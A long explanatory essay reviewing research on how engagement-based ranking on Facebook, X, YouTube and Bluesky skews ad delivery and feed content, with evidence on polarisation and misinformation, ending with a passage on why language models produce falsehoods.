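Researchers tested the effect of price by running identical ads with different budgets. The audiences were more than 55 percent male for ads with very low budgets and less than 45 percent male for ads with high budgets. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with little money lose the auctions to show them ads.

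Changing the content had a much larger effect. Audiences could be over 80 percent men for bodybuilding ads and over 90 percent women for cosmetics ads. The picture alone could produce most of this difference. An ad with text aimed at men and a picture aimed at women went mainly to women.

To test whether the system was only learning from users' early clicks, the researchers made the pictures more than 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the image data were still in the file. Facebook still delivered ads with "male" and "female" pictures to different audiences. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the likely cause was software that classified each image and predicted who would find it relevant.

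The researchers then ran ads for real jobs and asked Facebook to maximise clicks. At the extremes, the audience for lumber industry jobs was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75 percent Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72 percent Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached one that was about 51 percent Black.

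These were the researchers' own ads, so the figures don't describe the average job or housing ad on Facebook. But they show that the platform could skew an ad's delivery against the advertiser's wishes. Facebook had agreed in an earlier legal settlement to stop advertisers from using age, gender and certain kinds of location to target housing, job and credit ads, but such a ban can't prevent a skew that arises after the advertiser has chosen to include everyone.

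### What Meta changed

In June 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled a US Justice Department lawsuit accusing it of violating the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to stop offering a tool that helped housing advertisers find users who resembled their existing customers, and to change how it delivered housing ads. Its new Variance Reduction System compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an ad with those of the wider eligible audience, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads.

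Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues evaluated Meta's system for reducing the skew from outside the company in 2025. They found that it reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of individuals, and for letting Meta meet its targets by showing an opportunity to fewer people in every group. An earlier audit by some of the same researchers, published in 2024, found racial skew in Meta's delivery of ads for colleges, a type of ad the settlement didn't cover.

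The ad studies establish the third link more firmly than the Dutch audits do, because Ali and colleagues controlled the ads and saw different groups receive different information. The experiment with transparent pictures is strong indirect evidence for the second link, although the researchers couldn't inspect the system's objective. The first link holds for an employer who wanted to reach everyone qualified, but not for one who only wanted clicks. None of these studies followed users to see whether anyone missed a job or a home because they weren't shown an ad, and some users would have heard about the same openings elsewhere.

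## How ranking by engagement affects what people see

Facebook's ad system decided who saw a job ad partly by predicting who would respond to it. Social media feeds rank ordinary posts in much the same way, except that there are no bids, and the company itself decides how much each kind of response counts.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, the platform formerly called Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the system works. When a user opens the main feed, it gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere. A simple model discards the weaker candidates. A neural network then estimates how likely this user is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post, or to take one of several other actions. Finally, the system multiplies each probability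 by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight of that action. In 2023, X's weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A 4 percent chance of a reply therefore added more to a post's score (0.54) than a 100 percent chance of a like (0.5). The weights X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply to 5.

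An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a like is worth 1 and an emoji reaction is worth 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Interactions per 1,000 viewers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 110 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 80 | 0.24 |

Post B ranks first, although fewer people would interact with it. It would rank first with any emoji weight above 2 and lower with any weight below 2.

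The predictions in this example could be perfectly accurate. Li and Gao point out that a platform forecasts how users will react, but has to judge what each reaction is worth. Checking the forecasts can't show whether that judgement was sound, just as checking predicted costs against hospital bills couldn't show whether cost was a good measure of illness.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

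In January 2018, Facebook announced a change it presented as a move away from simply maximising engagement. Mark Zuckerberg said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Facebook's head of News Feed wrote that the company already ranked posts by signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them (Mosseri, 2018). It would now also predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends, and show those posts higher up. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompted a lot of discussion. Users would see more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses, and Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

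Facebook wanted to promote worthwhile conversation, but its ranking system could only score actions it could count. The new score gave some credit for likes and more for comments, shares and other reactions, according to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a commentary on the Wall Street Journal's reporting of leaked memos. A long exchange of insults could score highly because it produces many comments.

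Facebook introduced part of this weighting in 2017, before the 2018 announcement, when it began to count an emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", as five likes. This account comes from documents that the Washington Post obtained and The Week summarises in *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. One employee warned that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Nieman Lab (2021) reports that posts likely to draw emoji reactions were also likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait.

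In memos obtained by the Journal, Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew the comments and reactions that led to success on the platform. The researchers also concluded that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", as quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021).

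Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this change and the internal research that linked angry reactions to misinformation. In the invented example, if half of the emoji reactions to post B were angry, the change would cut B's score from 0.24 to 0.14 and put post A first.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the claim that the old formula had rewarded anger. All the emoji reactions had the same weight, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. The institute also argued that a less common reaction is a stronger sign of interest than a like, so it is reasonable to give it more weight.

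This is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook singled out anger for a reward. But platform-wide totals don't show what happened to political posts, which might draw angry reactions much more often. A reaction that shows strong interest can also show strong disapproval, and the formula counted both as reasons to show the post to more people.

### What the leaked documents can establish

The Facebook documents are valuable because the company's researchers could see data that outsiders couldn't. They show that staff foresaw the problem and that researchers later reported something like it. But the public knows this work mostly through news reports that quote short passages. Without the data and methods, outside researchers can't check how large the effects were or whether something else could explain them.

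The individual findings also support narrower claims than those in the headlines. The employee's warning in 2017 was a prediction. The finding about reshares comes from comparing reshared posts with other posts, not from comparing feeds before and after 2018. People might reshare false and violent posts at a high rate whatever the ranking formula, so the finding doesn't show how much more misinformation people saw because of the change. It is still good evidence that a reshare is a poor proxy for quality.

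### An audit of Twitter's feed

Published research on Twitter comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the platform's engagement-based feed with a chronological one for the same users. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023 and registered their hypotheses in advance.

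Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side.

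The table gives the average difference between the engagement and chronological feeds. The unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference in the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
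| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected were angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. Across tweets of all kinds, though, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections. The audit therefore shows a gap between engagement and preference for political tweets, but not a general dislike of ranked feeds.

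The engagement feed made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because companies keep algorithms that bring users back.

A reader's own politics can affect whether a tweet seems hostile, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets. The results were broadly the same. Participants recorded their views of each side immediately after reading each tweet, so those rows of the table show momentary reactions rather than lasting changes in attitude.

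The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. About 53 percent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 percent of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56 percent were Democrats, compared with 43 percent. Participants also rated twenty tweets one by one, whereas people scrolling normally skip most posts and may remember only a few.

### Separating the ranking from users' own choices

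Some hostile material reaches people because they chose it. Many of the earlier studies that found more engagement with emotional posts did not account for whom users followed, so the algorithm may have had little to do with the result. Studies of YouTube found that users often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations.

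The chronological feed in the Twitter audit helps with this problem because it reflects whom each user chose to follow. Users might still prefer the angriest posts from those accounts, in which case the algorithm would only be choosing what they would have chosen themselves. For political tweets, users' answers about whether they wanted to see similar tweets are evidence against this. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological one. For political tweets at least, the engagement objective seems to have matched people's behavior better than their stated preferences.

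Stated preferences are also an imperfect proxy for what people want, though a more direct one than clicks. Someone may be embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, or may say they don't want upsetting news that they would be sorry to miss.

The chronological feed isn't a perfect baseline either. It contained only tweets from accounts the user followed, while the engagement feed also included strangers' posts, so the comparison combines the effect of adding those posts with the effect of ranking. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write what it ranks highly. The audit may therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

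In a later experiment, researchers controlled the ranking themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users of the social network Bluesky, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One copied the engagement ranking used on major platforms, one used an algorithm meant to diversify the feed, and one was chronological. Northwestern University (2026) reports that people with the diversified and chronological feeds saw less contentious content than people with the engagement feed, and that Nature published the study in May 2026.

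Because assignment was random, the users' own tastes are unlikely to explain that difference. But the experiment used an imitation of a commercial algorithm, and Bluesky's users may differ from those of larger platforms. The experiment and the Twitter audit have different weaknesses, and both indicate that engagement ranking shows people more divisive political content than a chronological feed would.

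### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also tested what a feed based on stated preferences might contain. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and its tweets were happier, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

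When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. They could choose from only about twenty tweets per user, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find more civil posts from the other side, or it might find even more posts that flatter the reader. No user received these alternative feeds, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people would have kept using them.

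Researchers at Stanford University (2026) found a similar mismatch in an audit of X that measured users' broader values. The main feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. The team built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by those values, but acknowledges that the extension could echo a user's personal tastes.

### Why reactions differ from preferences

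One explanation is that people react to things they dislike. The Stanford researchers describe a tension within each user, who looks for agreeable content but responds to what provokes or offends. Another explanation is that the people who react most are unusual, so a ranking built from their reactions represents other users poorly.

Either could explain a pattern in politicians' tweets. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators about relations with the other party. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively. But when the researchers asked members of the broader public, people if anything preferred the constructive tweets.

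D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested what happens when the most active users have extreme views. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten news articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article in each list and said whether they would like or share it on social media. People who described their views as strongly left or right said yes about half the time, while everyone else said yes 30 to 40 percent of the time.

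That difference can change a ranking. Suppose a centrist article gets 100 clicks and 35 likes, while an article from a more extreme outlet gets 80 clicks and 40 likes. If only clicks count, the centrist article leads 100 to 80. If each click adds one point and each like adds 100, the other article leads 4,080 to 3,600. More people then see that article near the top of the list, where they are more likely to click on it.

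In the main experiment, 1,534 participants used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' behaviour. Some saw a common list ranked only by clicks. The others saw a list based on the behaviour of people with similar politics (left, centre or right), in which a click counted for one point and a like or share added 100 more.

Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 out of 10 in the common list, but fell to 3.9 in the list for left-leaning users and 5.5 in the list for right-leaning users. Left- and right-leaning participants clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often than with the common list. Participants in the centre showed no significant change.

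The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from rewarding engagement. In the researchers' simulations, raising either the reward or the degree of personalisation made clicks more extreme and more divided, but personalisation had the larger effect. D'Ignazi and colleagues write that Facebook's 2018 change went in the same direction as their second condition, because the change favoured both active engagement and interactions with friends. This may explain what happened at Facebook, but the study didn't test that explanation.

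The researchers gave each article the political rating of its outlet, and they combined outlets rated "left" with those rated "far left", and did the same on the right. An "extreme" article could therefore be an ordinary news report from a left-leaning newspaper. The researchers did only three separate runs for each topic and type of ranking, too few for a significant result when each run counts as one observation. When they instead treated single clicks, or blocks of 10 to 50 clicks, as separate observations, the shift towards extreme articles was significant for gender policies, vaccination and immigration, but not for climate change. The gap between what left- and right-leaning participants clicked on widened for every topic except gender policies.

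### False claims and unreliable sources

None of these findings shows that engagement ranking promotes falsehoods. The Twitter audit didn't measure whether tweets were true, and the ranking experiment didn't check the accuracy of the articles. Whether a post is hostile doesn't determine whether it is true, and a website with a poor record can publish accurate articles. Writers often cite evidence about one kind of content as if it applied to another.

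In theory, the same process can spread misinformation. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a platform where ideologically extreme users engage more than moderates. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases both misinformation and polarisation. Whether this happens on a real platform depends on who shares false posts there, and how often.

Li and Gao studied about 40 million tweets on X related to the 2024 US election. They classified tweets by the websites linked in them, and counted a tweet as low-credibility if it linked only to sites on a list of unreliable sources. This method labeled only about 2 percent of the tweets.

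Li and Gao then compared tweets with the same total engagement. On average, replies made up 33 percent of the replies, retweets and quotes for low-credibility tweets, and 46 percent for tweets that linked to mainstream news. Because X's formula is a sum, a tweet can make up for a lack of replies with other reactions. At the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the chance of a like offset a fall of one point in the chance of a reply. Li and Gao argue that this gives unreliable sources more exposure than they would get if the formula required some replies or quotes.

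To test this idea, they built a simplified copy of X's ranker and added a rule that lowers a tweet's score if it is unlikely to draw replies or quotes. In the simulation, low-credibility tweets' share of exposure fell by 5 to 8 percent at the settings they recommend, which would take a 22 percent share down to 20 or 21 percent. Changing the weights was less effective. About three-quarters of the 2,083 combinations they tried favoured low-credibility tweets more than the original weights did, and X's 2026 weights made no significant difference.

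The study's data don't show an overall advantage for unreliable sources, although its title implies that misinformation spreads faster on X. The average low-credibility tweet got about a third as many views on X as the average tweet linking to mainstream news. Some of that gap may reflect the larger followings of established outlets. But even among tweets with equal engagement, the copied formula gave low-credibility tweets a lower average score, 3.9 compared with 4.4. Li and Gao write that their rule narrows the "propagation gap", by which they mean that unreliable sources fall further behind.

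Li and Gao's rule also failed to pick out misleading claims. They had a language model rate 400 tweets, and the rule demoted the tweets rated misleading slightly less than the others. They also examined 851 tweets to which X users had attached public fact-checking notes, nearly all of which called the tweet misleading. These tweets depended less on likes and retweets than similar tweets without notes, so the rule would tend not to demote them. Li and Gao acknowledge this and don't present the rule as a way to detect misinformation. They explain that predictions of engagement contain little information about whether a claim is true.

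Other audits have found that X amplifies low-credibility content, as Li and Gao note, but those audits treat the algorithm as a whole and can't identify which part is responsible. The simulation can change one part at a time, but it is less realistic. Its ranker predicted only four kinds of reaction and used 18 pieces of information about each tweet and its author, while the real one uses several thousand.

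The proposed remedy also depends on replies being a sign of thought. Li and Gao classify replies as thoughtful because writing one takes more effort than clicking a button. Facebook gave extra weight to comments for a similar reason in 2018, and its researchers later found that publishers were using outrage to attract comments. A rule that favours tweets likely to draw replies could therefore reduce the reach of unreliable websites while increasing the reach of posts that start arguments.

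## Whether engagement ranking changes beliefs and attitudes

Audits of a feed measure which posts people see but can't show how those posts affect them, since a user may scroll past a false claim, reject it, or have believed it already. Researchers need field experiments to find out whether engagement ranking leaves people misinformed or more hostile.

### The 2020 election experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind ran on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either keep the usual ranking or get a chronological feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

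People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, defined as those with at least two misinformation reports against them. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in its chronological one, which is the opposite of what critics of engagement ranking would expect.

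The main attitude the researchers measured was affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing party. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel about each party from 0 to 100. Cunningham (2023), who compiled the published estimates, puts the effect at less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The new feed also did not significantly change people's views on issues, their ability to tell true claims from false ones, or whether they said they had voted.

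A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Reshares were a promising target because Facebook's own researchers had found that misinformation was especially common among them. Removing them greatly reduced the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). But participants got no better at judging what was true, and their knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 standard deviations, evidently because reshares had also been bringing them accurate news.

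### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that this altered the feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. Readers might conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm limits misinformation, when the effect came partly from the emergency changes.

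Using a different Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower between election day and early March 2021. According to *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (Beckwith, 2024), Guess and colleagues replied that the changes may limit how far their results apply to other periods but do not invalidate them. They agreed that readers should not apply the findings to versions of the algorithm that Facebook used at other times.

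By a rough calculation, the emergency changes might explain almost half of the gap in untrustworthy posts between the ranked and chronological feeds. For every 100 such posts in the chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length contained about 59. If the changes had removed 24 percent of untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed, it would have contained about 78 without them, which is still fewer than 100. This calculation assumes that the changes lasted for the whole experiment, which overstates their effect. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that election misinformation may have surged at the time, which would make 24 percent an underestimate. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

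The objection applies less directly to the attitude results. On average, participants answered the attitude questions about six weeks into the experiment, within days of the election, so the later changes had little time to affect their answers. Nobody outside Meta can check this properly, because the dates of most of the changes are not public. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* notes that a leaked congressional memo describes only 12 of the 63 measures.

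### Removing untrustworthy sources

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), from the same collaboration, tested more directly whether misinformation in a feed changes what people believe. The researchers removed posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This cut participants' exposure to those sources in their feeds by about 70 percent but had no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs.

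According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an assessment by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, the experiment lasted three months and included nearly 16,000 users, half of whom had the untrustworthy posts removed. None of the ten outcomes on each platform changed, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true from false. This was so even among the heaviest consumers of such content, although the estimates for that group are less precise.

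One likely reason is that most people had little misinformation to remove. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and the intervention removed about 3 of the 250 posts a participant viewed each day. But for the most exposed 2.5 percent of Facebook users, these sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. An average effect near zero could hide a real effect on these users.

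Rizoiu's most serious criticism is that a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice. Anything they missed stayed in both groups' feeds. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers flagged. Meta had also already cleaned up the comparison group's feeds with its emergency changes.

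The result is good evidence that removing known offenders for three months does little to change beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about how people came to hold those beliefs, because someone who has absorbed a false claim over several years won't necessarily drop it when the posts stop.

### Turning X's algorithm on

People in the Meta experiments had mostly used ranked feeds for years, so the researchers could test only the effect of turning ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of turning it on. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the assignment turned ranking on for some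 users and off for others.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept the feed they had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
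| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on every outcome except the last, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

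Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed conservative posts about 20 percent more often, liberal posts about 3 percent more often, and posts from news organisations 58 percent less often. Users who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of similar users who never switched.

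Gauthier and colleagues think this explains the asymmetry, because once someone follows an account, its posts keep appearing after the algorithm is off. If the same happens on Facebook, an experiment that switches people to a chronological feed will miss much of the effect the algorithm has already had.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed respond differently from the majority who kept the default. The effect of switching on was estimated from about 1,200 of these people. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality.

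It is also unclear whether the pursuit of engagement caused the shift. The ranked feed favoured popular posts, which had nearly five times as many likes on average. But the researchers note that the effects may also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and they couldn't vary the ranking formula to separate the owner's influence from that of engagement. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

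These outcomes are mostly opinions. A person who comes to care more about immigration, or to think less of Ukraine's president, has not necessarily adopted a false belief, and people will disagree about whether the change is harmful. The experiment is the best evidence that a deployed ranking algorithm changes political views, but it did not test whether the algorithm misinforms people.

### Hostility and beliefs about other people

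*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of content in users' feeds, whereas switching an algorithm on changes many at once. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, the extension moved those posts up in some users' feeds and down in others'.

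Participants who saw less of this content felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Cunningham reports that a national index of affective polarisation rose by about 25 points between 1978 and 2020, almost entirely because feelings about the other party worsened. A 2-point change equals roughly three years of that rise.

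In the X experiment, seven weeks of the platform's real algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. This is a reason for caution about combining Piccardi and colleagues' result with the Twitter audit, which found more hostile political posts in the engagement feed, to conclude that engagement ranking makes people more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts specifically for their hostility, whereas a commercial feed mixes hostile posts with entertainment and much else, so the difference in exposure to hostility may be too small to have the same effect.

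The Bluesky experiment described in the previous section comes closest to linking an engagement objective with false beliefs. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, people who used the engagement feed judged social norms less accurately and overestimated the animosity between the parties.

Here random assignment links the ranking to a mistaken belief about what other people think. Readers can form this belief even if every post is true. If the angriest users take up most of a feed, a reader can reasonably but wrongly infer that most people are angry. None of these experiments shows a ranking objective causing false factual beliefs through misinformation, or causing harmful acts such as violence.

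### YouTube recommendations

The main difficulty with YouTube is separating what the system recommends from what people were already looking for. Li and Gao recount earlier audits which found that viewers could get from moderate to radical channels by following recommendations. But this doesn't show that viewers do so, or that they wouldn't have found the same videos by searching.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with what they call counterfactual bots. For each real person they studied, several automated accounts watched the videos in that person's viewing history, so that YouTube built up a similar profile for each account. One bot then kept watching what the person had watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking one from the sidebar. The difference between what the first bot watched and what the others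 watched estimates what the person's own choices added.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate content, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, while the home page adjusted more slowly.

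This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations were pulling the average viewer towards extremes, but only for the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Bots have no beliefs to change, so the method can't show how the videos affect people who watch them, though it measures exposure with unusual care.

### Whether small effects add up

A small effect in an experiment doesn't necessarily mean that social media has had a small effect on society. Cunningham says the three Meta feed experiments cut each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15 percent for six weeks. The participants' friends and relatives kept their usual feeds, and the experiments couldn't undo years of earlier use.

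He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then be 0.3 to 0.6, compared with a national rise of about 1.1 over 40 years. Because the true effect in the experiments could be somewhat above 0.03, he concludes that the results are compatible with social media causing the entire rise. But the multiplier is a judgement, and others could reasonably choose a much lower one.

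Cunningham himself doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, for reasons separate from the experiments. Polarisation in the United States had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan content. Many other countries adopted social media without a similar increase in hostility between parties.

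Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about misinformation in a 2024 review for *Nature*. They find that exposure to false and inflammatory content is generally low and concentrated among a small group of people who are strongly motivated to seek it out. An algorithm that supplies more of this content may affect these people less than their own searching does, but the experiments give the least precise estimates for this group.

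Experiments in which people leave a platform involve a larger change but are harder to interpret. In 2018, researchers paid people to stop using Facebook for a month, and an index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham points out that the index included a question about how often participants had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would naturally change their answers. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. Leaving Facebook also removes everything else on it, so even a clear effect wouldn't show that the ranking was responsible.

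Researchers also cannot repeat the 2020 experiments under the same conditions. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021 to compete with TikTok, so the Instagram results describe a product that no longer exists. Meta has also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' intervention depended on that fact-checking, and UTS reports that the researchers expect exposure to falsehoods might rise considerably without the fact-checks.

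### Changing what the ranking rewards

If engagement is a poor proxy for what users value, a platform could survey users and rank posts by their predicted answers. Facebook tried this in 2020, according to a *New York Times* report that November. It asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and ranked posts lower if the model predicted that users would call them bad. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and adopted a milder version, which left more of those posts in the feed but did not reduce visits.

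Facebook therefore had a measure closer to what users said they valued, but it limited the measure's effect on the ranking to protect engagement. This choice is stronger evidence of the company's priorities than any formula, because Facebook had measured both outcomes before making it.

Removing the ranking altogether also reduces engagement, as the Meta and X experiments indicate. A narrower change may reduce it less. Psychoftech's *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* reports that some platforms have permanently stopped rewarding comments and shares on particular topics. Northwestern IPR's *Detox for social media* reports that, in the Bluesky experiment, the diversified feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users made the platform more enjoyable while preserving users' overall experience.

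Another approach, often called bridging, rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known deployed example, Community Notes, ranks fact-checking notes rather than posts. X developed it, and Meta adopted it in place of its American fact-checkers. A note appears only if users who have tended to disagree in the past rate it as helpful. This requirement makes it harder for one side to control the notes, but it also delays them. Posts with notes get fewer reshares, but UTS observes that the notes typically arrive after a post has gone viral.

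In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of alternative objectives. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new ranking algorithms, and used a browser extension to change what participants saw on three platforms at once. The experiment ran for six months during the 2024 US election. On average, the new algorithms reduced affective polarisation, and the researchers conclude that they did so without sacrificing engagement.

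This suggests that platforms can change their objectives more freely than Facebook's decision in 2020 implied. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect could be larger if a company also changed its phone apps. But the participants were a tiny share of each platform's users, so publishers and politicians had no reason to adapt their posts. They did adapt them after Facebook's change in 2018. A new objective that works well for a few thousand people could become a worse proxy once everyone who posts has an incentive to score highly on it.

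## Why language models state falsehoods, and whether training rewards it

Unlike a feed, which selects posts that people have written, a language model writes the text itself. When that text is false, the error may come from the training data, from gaps in what the model learned, or from how its developers scored its answers. Hadshar called falsehoods a less clear case of specification gaming than the healthcare score because only some of these causes involve an objective that rewards the wrong thing.

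### Predicting the next word

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and learns to predict each word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability it gives to a whole passage is the product of these predictions:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ given w₁) × … × p(wₙ given w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

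Training adjusts the model to give as much probability as possible to passages people wrote. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Neither process checks whether a sentence is true. Truth matters only indirectly, because much of what people write is true. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains, the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

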